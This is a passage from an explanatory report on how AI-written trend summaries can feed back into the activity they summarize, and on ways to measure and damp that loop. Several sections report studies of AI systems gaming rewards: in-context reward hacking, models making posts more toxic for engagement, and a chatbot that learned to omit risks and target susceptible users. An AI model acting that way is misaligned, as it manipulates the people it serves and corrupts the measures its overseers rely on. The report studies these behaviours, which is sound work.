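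Hudson lists several ways this could happen without a developer intending it. A model might learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score. A model trained only on historical data might start to use its influence once its forecasts are public. Developers might also choose among finished models by their results, or competition between companies might have the same effect.

### How selection reveals a hidden incentive

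*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested the effect of selection. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its users like or by driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it with enough training.

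In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns a full point more in the next. The agent is supposed to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect. Similarly, a forecaster should predict today's topics well without making tomorrow's easier to predict.

Standard learners defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated, although the reward had not changed. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round tended to score higher when the method compared them, so it copied them more often. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons strengthened the effect.

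Cooperation also arose without any selection. In three out of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, a common method, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. The agent usually repeated its last choice, so it mostly cooperated in rounds that already carried the bonus from earlier cooperation. This made cooperating seem more rewarding than it was.

The researchers could hide the incentive again by *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that the bonus from one learner's cooperation goes to a rival. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the standard learners. With only ten learners and a comparison after every round, however, the swapped learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

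Swapping did not work well in a simulated news service, where users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender put first and came back more often if they liked it. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Below about 60 percent accuracy, however, recommenders with selection changed their users less than those without it. Krueger and colleagues built the influence on users into the simulation, so their results show that selection can strengthen such influence but not how strong it is on a real site.

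A platform could reveal the same incentive through ordinary product testing. Suppose it runs 20 versions of a summarizer in 20 cities, and each version also forecasts the next week's trends. Every week, the platform replaces the four least accurate versions with copies of the four most accurate. A version that mentions the mayor in every story may make local trends easier to predict, and the platform would copy it for its accuracy. This could happen even if the developer had trained every version only to imitate good summaries. Moving the versions to new cities each day would give competing versions some of that advantage, but the news simulation suggests that this might not be enough.

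### Learning from feedback without new weights

A summarizer can also adapt without changes to its weights if its input shows how earlier summaries performed. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues studied this as *in-context reward hacking*. In one example, a language model posts on Twitter to attract engagement. It receives its earlier posts as input and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

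*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also describes models that exploit a reward in this way after deployment. *COBALT* (2026) found considerable in-context reward hacking in recent models on programming tasks where some of the tests were wrong. The models could change their code in response to the test results but could not change the tests. Programming is very different from summarizing news, but the experiment suggests that newer models still have the problem.

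If Grok received its last three headlines and the number of clicks on each, it could adopt the style that had drawn the most clicks. If it received only new posts, its input would contain no score to improve. X has not disclosed which case is closer to the truth.

Developers can also try to improve a model's results by repeatedly revising its standing instructions, or *system prompt*, without changing its weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with changing the weights and with choosing among several outputs. It argues that how far each method moves a model from its original behavior is not enough to rank the three by how vulnerable they are.

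People can at least read prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used software to improve system prompts for tasks whose scoring could be exploited. The resulting prompts described the exploits in plain language, and deleting those passages improved the model's behavior while keeping its legitimate gains. On a trends page, an instruction such as "name someone to blame in the headline" would stand out in a prompt, but the same habit could go unnoticed if the model had learned it in its weights.

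### What models write when clicks are the reward

Training a summarizer only to match reference summaries does not reward it for influencing trends, because its score depends on texts that exist before anyone reads its summaries. It may still copy the exaggerations in those texts, and its summaries may still drive a feedback loop. If the developer trains it on clicks instead, its score depends on what readers do.

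*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest to testing this on news. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote social media posts about news articles. Another language model played twenty readers, who chose between pairs of posts. The researchers then trained the writers on the winning posts and, in one version, on the readers' comments as well.

With comments included, the trained Qwen beat the original in 57.5 percent of comparisons, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. One post inflated the number of deaths reported in an article. The abstract includes this increase in disinformation but omits the result for Llama, which won 52.4 percent of comparisons while its disinformation rate fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Training for engagement therefore doesn't make every model less truthful. But even an accurate summary can drive a loop,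 since a headline that attracts more clicks also raises a topic's activity.

The readers in that experiment only chose between posts. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated users whose later actions affected the score. Some users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to give better ratings afterward. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. It raised its score by changing what users did, as in the example of the exaggerated trend forecast.

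Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this scenario is unrealistic. In another experiment, however, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful advice, and the chatbot learned to recognize them while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. If summaries were personalized and trained on clicks, a test that averaged over all readers could miss a similar effect.

Companies use clicks to train models that write for the public, but the published examples are advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, a system at Meta. Meta compared past ads that differed only in their text and used the results to train a model that scores wording by its likely clicks. It then trained AdLlama to write text with high scores. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, click-through rates were 6.7 percent higher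 with AdLlama than with a model trained to imitate selected ads. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren et al., 2025) reports gains on a large shopping platform from a model trained on feedback from live ads.

The Meta trial is good evidence that training on clicks changes how people respond to short texts. But AdLlama learned from past results, so changing people's future clicks could not improve its score during training. Clicks on an ad also don't determine what the next advertiser sells, whereas clicks on a trend can help determine what the next summary is about.

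Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed summarizer has learned to steer trends for a better score. X's help pages and published feed code don't show whether clicks or later trends influence how X trains or prompts Grok to write summaries, so outsiders cannot tell whether an incentive to steer trends exists there. A model that only summarized popular posts could have written both the false headline about missiles in Tel Aviv and the misleading summary about Jaguar, so neither is evidence of steering.

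## How can a platform measure its own influence on the signal?

Google had this problem with Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The original 2008 model relied on 45 search terms whose popularity had closely followed figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In February 2013, Nature reported that the service was predicting more than twice the CDC's figure. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks.

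In 2014, David Lazer and colleagues argued that changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause of the errors in Flu Trends than the usual explanation, which was that alarming news coverage had made healthy people search for the flu. A panic in one winter, they objected, could not explain more than two years of errors. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, so a person who looked up the flu might see a suggestion to search for flu treatments. By February 2012, it was also listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Searches for treatments, and for ways to tell a cold from the flu, closely tracked the errors in Flu Trends. Google usually based its suggestions on what other people had searched for, so searches led to suggestions that produced more searches, and Flu Trends counted these as signs of illness.

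The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 terms and Lazer and colleagues had to look for similar ones. The errors were also fixable. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, combined the service's estimates with CDC figures from the preceding weeks, which reduced the mean squared error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in the bad 2012–13 season.

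The correction worked without anyone knowing why the searches had changed, because doctors' offices provided a count that did not depend on Google. A trends page has no independent count of how many people would have posted about a bridge closure if they had never seen a summary of it, so the platform has to produce the comparison itself.

### Estimating the gain from successive rounds

The easiest method uses only the counts a platform already has. Suppose a topic draws 100, 150 and 175 posts in three successive rounds, and there is no damping. In the simple loop, the first increase of 50 posts raises the topic's prominence by 50, which brings in 25 more posts in the next round, so the feedback gain *g* is 25/50 = 0.5. The stable signal *s* is then 150 − 0.5 × 100 = 100, and the loop will settle at 100/(1 − 0.5) = 200 posts per round.

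Hardt proved that two updates are enough in this model, however far the loop is from settling. With damping, the gain is the ratio of the two increases multiplied by 1 + δ. The method works only while activity is changing, since both increases are zero once the loop has settled. For a settled topic, a platform would first have to disturb the loop, perhaps by making the summary less prominent for one round.

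The more serious problem is that the calculation requires *s* to stay the same. Hardt warns that if the stable signal or the gain changes over time, the ratio gives the gain only with further assumptions about those changes. News changes *s* all the time. If the summary had no effect, and interest in the bridge grew from 100 to 150 to 175 because people were setting off for home, the calculation would still give a gain of 0.5.

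It can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the true gain is 0.5 and *s* is 100 for the first two rounds, but a new detail about the closure raises *s* to 130 in the third. The counts are then 100, 150 and 205. The increases are 50 and 55, which gives an estimated gain of 1.1, so a loop that would settle appears to be growing without limit. If *s* fell to 75 instead, the third count would still be 150, and the summary would seem to have no influence.

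Small counts make this worse. If people post independently, the difference between counts of 150 and 175 has a standard error of about 18 posts from chance alone, and the estimate depends on a difference of only 25. A platform could reduce this noise by averaging over thousands of topics, but the average would hide the differences in gain between topics, which can put them in the wrong order.

Errors in such estimates also carry forward when a platform acts on them. If it overestimates interest in a topic and displays the topic more prominently, the error affects the posts it counts next. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* derives margins of error that account for these inherited errors. In its experiments, conventional margins, which account only for the current round's sampling error, often did not include the true stable point.

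Standard software for detecting *drift*, a change in the data that a model receives, doesn't solve the problem either, because it doesn't show whether the model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) proposes a detector for drift that comes from a model's own predictions. The tests used generated data and three datasets with this kind of drift added, so it is unclear how well the detector would work on breaking news.

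### Hiding the summary from some users

A platform can run an experiment to separate the effect of its summary from the effect of the news. It picks a *hold-out group* at random, never shows that group the summary, and compares the group's posts with everyone else's. The news reaches everyone, so it doesn't account for a difference between the groups.

Suppose a platform has a million users and hides its summaries from half of them. During a power outage, the half with summaries writes 1,350 posts about it and the other half writes 1,050. Doubling both numbers gives estimates of 2,700 posts if everyone saw the summaries and 2,100 if nobody did, so the summaries seem to cause 600 extra posts.

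That would be right if the two groups never read each other's posts. But suppose that every four posts lead to one reply, and that replies are equally likely to come from either group. The outage prompts 1,500 posts, and summaries would directly prompt another 600 if everyone saw them. The totals, including replies to replies, are as follows.

| Who sees the summaries | Posts by the first half | Posts by the second half | Total |
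|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Only the first half | 1,350 | 1,050 | 2,400 |
| Everyone | 1,400 | 1,400 | 2,800 |

The true effect is therefore 800 posts, but the experiment measures only 600. Held-out users write 50 more posts than they would without summaries, because they reply to people who saw one. The other half writes 50 fewer than it would if everyone saw the summaries, because it has less to reply to. Making the hold-out group smaller does not remove this error. In this example, whatever the group's size, the experiment measures the 600 posts that the summaries prompt directly and misses the 200 replies that follow. It misses a larger share of the effect when posts draw more replies. If every two posts led to another one, it would measure only half of the effect.

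A hold-out group also weakens the loop it is meant to measure. Suppose nobody replies to anyone, the stable signal is 90 posts per 100,000 people, and the gain is 0.5. If everyone sees the summaries, activity settles at 180. If only half do, the platform counts fewer posts and makes the topic less prominent. People with summaries then settle at 150 and people without them at 90, so the measured effect is 60 rather than the full 90. The topic's prominence is set by the average of the two groups, which is 120. If the platform has recorded that prominence, it can still recover the gain by dividing 60 by 120. Without replies, this second error is small when the hold-out group is small.

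The comparison can show changes in content as well as volume. If held-out residents write about the flooded detour while everyone else writes about the mayor, the summary has changed what people write about, even if both groups post equally often.

Hiding the summaries of randomly chosen topics, instead of hiding all summaries from randomly chosen people, can cause the opposite error. Suppose people have a fixed amount of time to post, and every topic would draw 1,000 posts without summaries. If the platform summarizes half of the topics, those might draw 1,100 posts each and the others 900. The summaries appear to add 200 posts per topic, but if the platform summarized every topic, each would draw 1,000 again.

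### Why companies' own tests can mislead them

Companies have met a related problem in A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a product. Companies that test two recommendation algorithms this way often train both on the pooled data from all users, so each algorithm learns partly from clicks that the other produced. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias* and reports finding it in a large live test on a global recommender system and in simulations.

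A summary loop could have this bias even if the model never learns, because the platform counts and summarizes both test groups' posts together. Suppose a platform tests sober headlines against excited ones. If the excited headlines produce a wave of angry posts, the model will summarize those posts for the readers of sober headlines too. The two styles will then look more alike than they would if each ran alone.

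*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that giving each group completely separate data removes the bias but is often infeasible. For algorithms that learn, separation also leaves each version with less data than it would have in normal use. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the data together and trains a model to predict how likely each data point is to appear under either algorithm, then uses these predictions as weights. This may work for clicks on existing videos, but it is harder to see how it would work for a post that nobody would have written without a particular headline.

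### Randomizing whole cities

If people mostly reply to others in their own city, a platform can reduce the error from replies by showing summaries in some cities and not in others. In the power outage example, suppose 80 percent of replies come from the same city and the rest come evenly from everywhere. Randomizing by city would give an estimate of 750 posts, compared with 600 from randomizing individual users and a true effect of 800. The platform would also have to count posts and write summaries separately for each group of cities, or activity from one group would still influence what the other sees.

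Testing by city makes the estimate less precise. Everyone in a city reacts to the same local events, so a million users in 40 cities are closer to 40 observations than to a million. A single stadium fire could hide the effect of the summaries or create a false one. Running the test longer and comparing each city with its own past both help.

Cities are also a poor match for many online communities. Fans of a singer may live in a hundred cities and talk mostly to each other. A platform could instead group users by whom they reply to, but the groups would never be completely separate, and a topic that everyone is discussing would cross all of them. Brennan and colleagues tested three designs: a cluster design, one that also splits the training data by group, and one that splits both the users and the items. All three reduced symbiosis bias somewhat, but each had new problems.

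### Counting only people who had not seen the summary

A platform can avoid running an experiment by using its *exposure logs*, which record who saw which summary and when. It could then estimate the stable signal from posts by people who had not seen the summary. The logs remove most of the guesswork from this method. Schlessinger and colleagues did something similar from outside Twitter and had to guess from the follower network who had found a hashtag through the trends page.

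They don't remove selection bias, because people who see a summary differ from people who don't. Suppose a platform has 20,000 heavy users, who write 10 posts about a topic per 1,000 people, and 80,000 light users, who write 1 post per 1,000 people. Suppose also that the summary has no effect, so they write 280 posts in total whether or not it appears. Heavy users open the app more often, so 15,000 of the 20,000 see the summary, compared with 20,000 of the 80,000 light users.

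People who saw the summary write 170 posts, or 4.9 per 1,000 users, compared with 110 posts, or 1.7 per 1,000, from those who did not. The summary appears to have almost tripled the rate of posting. If the platform applies the lower rate to all 100,000 users, it gets a stable signal of 169 posts and concludes that the summary caused 40 percent of the posts, when it caused none.

Comparing heavy users only with heavy users, and light users with light users, solves the problem here because the platform knows how active each user is. But it usually doesn't know why someone opened the app. During a power outage, a person may open it to look for news about the outage, see the summary, and write a post they would have written anyway. The platform can't identify that person beforehand from records of past activity.

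A record of *provenance*, meaning where a text came from and which earlier texts it drew on, would be more specific. The platform could mark posts that people started from the trends page, or that quote a phrase that first appeared in the summary. These marks would identify copying fairly well, but the path by which a post arose is not quite the same as its cause. They would miss people who heard about the story from a friend who had read the summary, and would wrongly count people who had already decided to post before they clicked on the summary.

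### Correcting the logs with probabilities

Recommender researchers use a more systematic correction for who saw what, called *propensity weighting*. The platform records how likely it was to show an item to each person, and divides each response by that probability. Responses from people who were unlikely to see the item then count for more, since they stand in for similar people who did not see it.

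Suppose a trends page shows a story to 80 percent of 1,000 interested readers, and 200 of them click. It shows the story to only 10 percent of 1,000 less interested readers, and five click. The raw click rate is 205 out of 900, or 23 percent. To correct for the uneven exposure, the platform can divide each group's clicks by the share of the group that saw the story. The 200 clicks become 250 and the five become 50, which gives 300 clicks among 2,000 readers. The platform could expect this corrected rate of 15 percent if everyone saw the story.

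This requires some randomness in what people see. If every screen always shows the top story, there is no data on people who did not see it, and weighting cannot replace that data. Very small probabilities are also a problem because they give each click a large weight. In the example, each of the five clicks counts as ten, so one extra click would noticeably change the result.

Many recommenders break the requirement by never showing a person the same item twice, which makes the probability of a repeat zero. If a recommender could not have shown someone a movie in one round, the method in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, by Karl Krauth, Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan, uses that person's response from a round when the recommender could have shown it. The method also relies on the fact that past clicks affect new recommendations only through the recommender's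 estimates of people's tastes. The platform has those estimates, so it can calculate the probabilities it needs and then change the weights in training.

In one simulation by Krauth and colleagues, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the method reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. In their other simulations, a recommender that learned from randomly chosen items usually predicted ratings more accurately than one that used the method. They did not test the method on a live platform.

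Two of the method's assumptions fit trends poorly. The first is that people's response to a recommendation stays the same over time, but a fifth summary of the bridge closure does not get the same response as the first. The researchers say that the method can be extended to changing preferences, though the platform would then need a good model of how they change. The second assumption is that showing an item to one person does not affect anyone else's rating in the same round, but trends grow largely because people affect each other. Weighting could therefore give a trends page a better estimate of which stories readers like, but it would not count the posts that a summary caused through replies.

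### What outsiders can measure

Regulators and researchers usually have neither the logs nor the power to run experiments on a platform. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure that they can still use. *Performative power* is the largest average change in people's behavior that a firm could cause by choosing a different action from a given set:

*P* = the maximum, over all available actions *f*, of the average distance between *z*(*u*) and *z_f*(*u*)

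Here *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, and *z_f*(*u*) is what the same person would do if the firm took action *f*. Anyone using the measure has to choose which people, behavior and actions to include. For a trends page, the behavior could be clicks on a story, and the actions could be every possible order of the stories.

Because *P* is a maximum, the effect of any single action is a lower bound for it. If an outsider shows that swapping two items changes behavior by a certain amount, the platform's power must be at least that large. The outsider doesn't need to know how the platform's algorithm works. Hardt and colleagues also proved that a firm with little performative power can gain little predictive accuracy by steering people, so *P* would limit how much accuracy a summarizer could gain by learning to exaggerate its forecasts.

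Their worked example comes from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Search engines rank ads by a score, so an ad that barely wins the top slot is much like one that barely misses it. Comparing such ads showed that the top slot added 0.0048 clicks per impression, or about five clicks for every 1,000 times an ad appeared. Ads in the second slot received about 23 clicks per 1,000, so moving up raised clicks by 21 percent. Performative power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.0048, if the ads one person sees do not affect what others click on.

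In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment on Google and Bing without the companies' help. They wrote a browser extension that hid each page of search results for about 40 milliseconds while it randomly either rearranged the page or left it alone. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

When the extension swapped Google's first two results, the original top result's share of clicks fell from 43 to 24 percent. Moving that result down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. In searches where Google displayed shopping boxes, moving the top result down one place and adding ads and boxes above it together reduced its clicks by 66 percent.

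In every arrangement, the result that the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine had ranked results by clicks, its own data would therefore have seemed to support any of these rankings, just as a trends page's data can seem to support a ranking that the page created. Google's original order was still informative, because its top choice drew more clicks in first place than the other results did in that position. The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact numbers may not hold for everyone, but the European Commission had reported a similar effect for British users when a result moved down two places.

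The same approach could work on X. An extension could hide Grok's summaries from some volunteers, or change their order, and record what the volunteers click on. There would be too few volunteers to affect the shared count much, so the loop would continue as before. But the extension would measure only the direct effect on each reader and miss other people's replies.

Posts would also be much harder to study than clicks because they are rare. If a summary raises the rate from 2 to 2.6 posts per 1,000 people, an experiment needs about 100,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference for a single story. A smaller panel could combine many stories over several months, but it would measure only the average effect and could easily miss the few topics with gains above 1. Its result would also be a lower bound on the platform's influence, so a small effect would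 not prove that the influence is small.

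## Which design changes keep the loop stable, and what do they cost?

A platform can weaken a summary loop without knowing the exact feedback gain. It can make prominence respond less to activity, change which posts it counts or gives to the model, make the summary less visible, or stop publishing it. Companies have tried several of these measures on other products, but nobody seems to have published a trial on a live trend summary. Most of the evidence therefore comes from theory, simulations and comparable cases.

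### Damping

With damping, the platform sets a topic's prominence by dividing its activity by 1 + δ, and the prominence settles at *s*/(1 + δ − *g*). Without damping, topic A (*s* = 10, *g* = 0.2) wrongly ended up behind topic B (*s* = 6, *g* = 0.6). The table shows where the same two topics settle as damping increases.

| Damping (δ) | Prominence of A | Prominence of B | Self-caused share of B's activity |
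|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 15 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 30% |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 12% |

Any damping δ above 0.2 puts A first. Topics with closer stable signals need much more damping. If B's stable signal were 9.5 instead of 6, δ would have to be above 7.2 to put A first.

Damping also prevents runaway growth. Developers normally penalize large predictions to keep a machine learning model from fitting noise, but Hardt uses the penalty to control feedback. Setting δ to twice the gain is always enough, because each round then removes more than half of the remaining distance to the stable point. A platform that knows only that its gains are positive and at most 1.5 could safely choose δ = 3. Damping works on negative gains too. With δ = 1, the count that alternated between 10 and 0 at a gain of −1 settles at 6.7.

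These results assume that a lower score makes a topic less visible. If a page always fills the same ten slots with the ten highest-scoring topics, halving every score changes nothing. To damp the loop, the platform would have to use smaller headlines, show the topics to fewer people, leave slots empty, or fill them with something it did not choose by activity. All of these give up space the platform could use to attract clicks.

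The main drawback for users is that they learn of real emergencies later. Suppose that, without summaries, a chemical leak would draw 10 posts in the first round and the number would double each round. The gain is 0.6, and the platform moves a topic to the top of every home page when its prominence reaches 100. The leak reaches the top in the fourth round without damping, the fifth with δ = 0.2, and the sixth with δ = 1. If the platform updates once an hour, the stronger damping delays the news by two hours. The platform could exempt events that emergency services have confirmed, though it would still be slow to highlight unconfirmed ones.

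A platform that had measured each topic's gain, for instance with hold-out groups, could subtract the posts that the summary caused and rank topics by the rest. This could work better than damping every topic equally, but it would need a separate gain for each topic, and a new topic has no history from which to estimate one.

### Why waiting can make things worse

Updating the summaries less often does not lower the gain per round, so a loop with a gain of 1.1 still runs away, only more slowly. Delay can also cause swings, because the platform is reacting to old counts. Someone in a shower can similarly end up too hot by continuing to turn up the hot water before the warmth arrives.

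Suppose a platform wants to hold a topic at 100 posts per round, and activity has just jumped from 100 to 140. Each round, the platform changes the topic's prominence by the amount that should cancel the count's difference from 100. With current counts, activity returns to 100 in the next round. With counts that are one round old, activity goes 140, 140, 100, 60, 60, 100, 140 and keeps swinging, because when activity is back at 100, the platform is still responding to the earlier count of 140 and cuts prominence again.

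Correcting only a quarter of the difference each round prevents the swings, but activity takes longer to come back down and is still above 110 four rounds after the jump. A platform with slow data therefore has to make small corrections, even if its operators would like to stop a false story at once.

### Changing which posts count

Instead of responding less to the count, a platform can leave out posts that react to its summary. If it could recognize half of those posts on every topic, it would halve every gain. Topics A and B would then settle at 11.1 and 8.6, in the right order, and posts unrelated to the summary would keep their full weight.

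A filter that drops reactions to a summary would also drop corrections of a false one. In the example of the rusted bridge cables, it would drop "The inspectors haven't said anything about rust" along with "Who let the cables rust?" The platform could instead leave both posts out of the count but still give them to the model, which would weaken the loop without hiding the correction.

*Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (2021) offers some evidence that adjusting for what people saw can work. It simulated a recommender of scientific papers that repeatedly trained on responses to its own suggestions. The correction kept the share of suggested papers from other fields stable, whereas that share kept falling without it. In tests on two real datasets, the correction hardly changed how many of the right papers appeared among the top 100 suggestions, but their average position got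 worse. The result is encouraging for ranking stories, but citing a paper is slower and more private than joining a trend, and the method does not address replies.

A platform could also require several independent sources before it summarizes a story. In January 2017, Facebook began choosing topics for its Trending list by how many publishers were covering them, so a single popular article was no longer enough. A similar rule on X would probably have blocked the headline about missiles hitting Tel Aviv, because the posts behind it were copies of one text.

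But some publishers write articles about whatever is trending, so they are not independent of the loop. The rule would also delay stories that only local people know about. If one resident reports that the detour around the bridge is flooding, there may be no second source for hours.

Liu recommends that systems which collect evidence track which texts derive from others, so that they don't count rewrites of one account as separate accounts. Suppose 40 people reword the same rumor and three others describe what they saw themselves. The rumor leads 40 to 3 if the system counts posts, but trails 3 to 1 if it counts sources. Liu did not test this proposal. The hard part would be telling copies from independent reports that agree, because 500 people who hear the same explosion will write very similar posts, and a filter that relied on wording could count them as one witness.

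Giving newer material more weight is easier, and it makes old errors lose their influence sooner. It has helped with star ratings. Xie and colleagues found that suitable weighting rules made ratings converge on a product's true quality 41 percent faster in Amazon data and 62 percent faster in TripAdvisor data. On a trends page, however, the newest posts are the most likely to be reactions to the latest summary, so the same rule could strengthen the loop.

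### Taking out the disputed detail

A summarizer could also report a disagreement without repeating the disputed claim, for example by writing "Users disagree about why the bridge closed" instead of "Users blame rusted cables." Liu tested this in October 2026 in the simulated communities where recycled articles had made complete false claims slightly more common.

Liu selected second-round articles by GLM and DeepSeek that reported the false version without endorsing or rejecting it. In each, an edit replaced only the false detail with something vague. For example, a sentence that placed NASA's briefing in Houston now placed it "in one location." The correct version, the attributions and the number of words stayed the same. Each model then wrote new articles, some from the original texts and some from the edited ones.

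The edits made almost no difference. For the twelve main facts, the complete false claim appeared without a rejection in 35 of 48 articles based on the original texts and in 36 of 48 based on the edited ones. In a second run, the count was 36 for both. Another model's labels for the same articles gave counts of 38 for the original texts and 34 for the edited ones in the first run, and 34 and 35 in the second.

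The writers could still get the false version from half of the twelve texts they received. After the edit removed Houston from the earlier articles, GLM again wrote that most posts placed the briefing there. Cleaning up a platform's own summaries is therefore unlikely to help much while thousands of posts repeat a rumor.

The test was also fairly weak. Liu could edit only 28 of the 60 earlier articles, which included some about three additional facts. In 13 of the 30 combinations of fact and model, nothing changed, so no effect was possible. The edits did affect one of the additional facts, a false quotation. GLM repeated it in both of its articles when given the original texts and in neither when given the edited ones, and the second run gave the same result. DeepSeek followed this pattern only in the first run.

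Vague summaries are also less useful to readers, because someone who has already heard that rust closed the bridge learns nothing from a summary that mentions only a disagreement. Liu accepts that an article debunking a claim may have to state it exactly, and suggests leaving out the detail only when the article's purpose doesn't require it.

### Caps, chance and placement

The simplest change to the display is to cap prominence. With a cap of 100, a topic with a stable signal of 10 and a gain of 1.1 settles at 120 posts per round instead of growing without limit. But a wildfire that draws 5,000 posts without any summary would also have a prominence of 100, so the display wouldn't distinguish a disaster from a joke that grew because it was summarized.

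A platform can also choose part of the display at random. If activity determines 90 percent of a topic's prominence and a random draw determines the rest, a gain of 0.9 becomes 0.81. The loop then multiplies the topic's own interest by about five instead of ten. The random draws also produce the variation that the platform needs to measure its own influence. The drawbacks are that some of the page goes to topics few people want to read about, and that a random draw can give a self-reinforcing topic enough prominence to start growing.

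Where posts appear in a feed may matter more than how many are added. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) simulated 13,835 users with a language model. In each of 20 rounds, a user received a feed of 40 real posts from X and could like, comment, repost or follow. Two added news posts drew an estimated 0.23 reactions per round at random positions and 1.62, about seven times as many, in first and third place. Adding four posts at random positions instead of two raised the figure only from 0.23 to 0.36.

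If people behaved this way, moving a summary down the page would reduce its gain far more than shortening the list of stories. The experiments with real readers and searchers showed smaller effects in the same direction. The simulated effect may be too large, because the model read all 40 posts at once and may have favored the top of the list for reasons unrelated to how people scroll. Li and colleagues compared their results for added posts with a study of real people, but not their results for position.

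Lower placement means fewer people see a good summary, which may be one reason Weibo's summaries had so little influence.

Warning labels have almost no drawbacks, but they probably won't help much. X placed disclaimers on both the missile headline and the Jaguar summary. A disclaimer doesn't change the ranking or the count, so it weakens the loop only if it leads readers to click and post less. A label showing how much of a topic's activity resulted from earlier summaries would be more informative, but the platform would first have to measure that share.

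### Six changes on a simulated platform

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, tested six changes that researchers had proposed for improving online debate. They simulated a social network of 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on a US election survey. The users could post about news headlines, repost, and follow each other. Five of the ten posts in each timeline came from accounts the user followed, and the other five were mostly popular posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Reposts therefore made a post more visible, which brought it more reposts, much as in a summary loop.

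In the unmodified network, 10 percent of the posts received 90 percent of the reposts. Users mostly followed people from their own party, and strongly partisan users had slightly more followers. The table gives the highest repost count under each change, averaged over five runs.

| Change | Highest repost count | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | |
| Newest posts first | 57 | Partisan users gained relative influence |
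| Less visibility for popular posts | 121 | No measurable effect on partisanship |
| More posts from the other party | 181 | Little effect on whom users followed |
| More empathetic and reasoned posts | 180 | Less partisan influence, but attention somewhat more concentrated overall |
| Hidden repost and follower counts | 169 | Users reposted and followed more often |
| Hidden biographies | 200 | Little effect |

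Showing the newest posts first reduced concentration by far the most because a post's popularity no longer affected whether strangers saw it. The Gini coefficient for reposts fell from 0.94 to 0.73. Reposts were still very unequal because users kept passing posts on to their own followers. A trends page that ignored activity would likewise stop its own loop but not ordinary word of mouth. The change also gave extreme posts more influence, which Larooij and Törnberg suggest happened because those posts stood out more when the feed no longer favored popular ones. They also note that people tend to use real platforms less when feeds are chronological.

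Hiding the counts had little effect, and it may even have made users less selective. They followed someone in 82 percent of opportunities, up from 74 percent. However, the ranking still used the counts, so the change only hid them from users. In the Music Lab, visible download counts strongly affected which songs participants tried. This is better evidence about the effect of visible counts because the participants were people rather than a language model.

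Larooij and Törnberg made each change more extreme than a company probably would, so they regard the effects as upper limits. The simulation contains no summaries, doesn't model whether people would enjoy using the modified network, and is hard to check against real behavior. Its most useful result for trends is that the changes often reduced one problem but worsened another, so a platform that tracked only concentration would miss some of the harm.

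### Editors, pauses and removal

Human review can stop a false headline before anyone reacts to it, but it is expensive if the summaries change often. A platform with 50 regional pages, 20 stories on each and hourly updates would have 1,000 summaries to check per hour. At two minutes each, that would require about 33 editors on duty at all times. Reviewing only new stories and major revisions would cost less, but small revisions can add up to a large change. Review also does not lower the gain of an accurate summary.

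Using editors can also expose a platform to accusations of political bias, as happened with Facebook's Trending feature. When it started in 2014, contractors chose from topics that software had detected, and wrote a short description of each. In May 2016, a former contractor told the website Gizmodo that colleagues had kept conservative news off the list. Facebook denied any systematic bias, but in August it dismissed the contractors and dropped the written descriptions. Within days, the list promoted a false story that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly.

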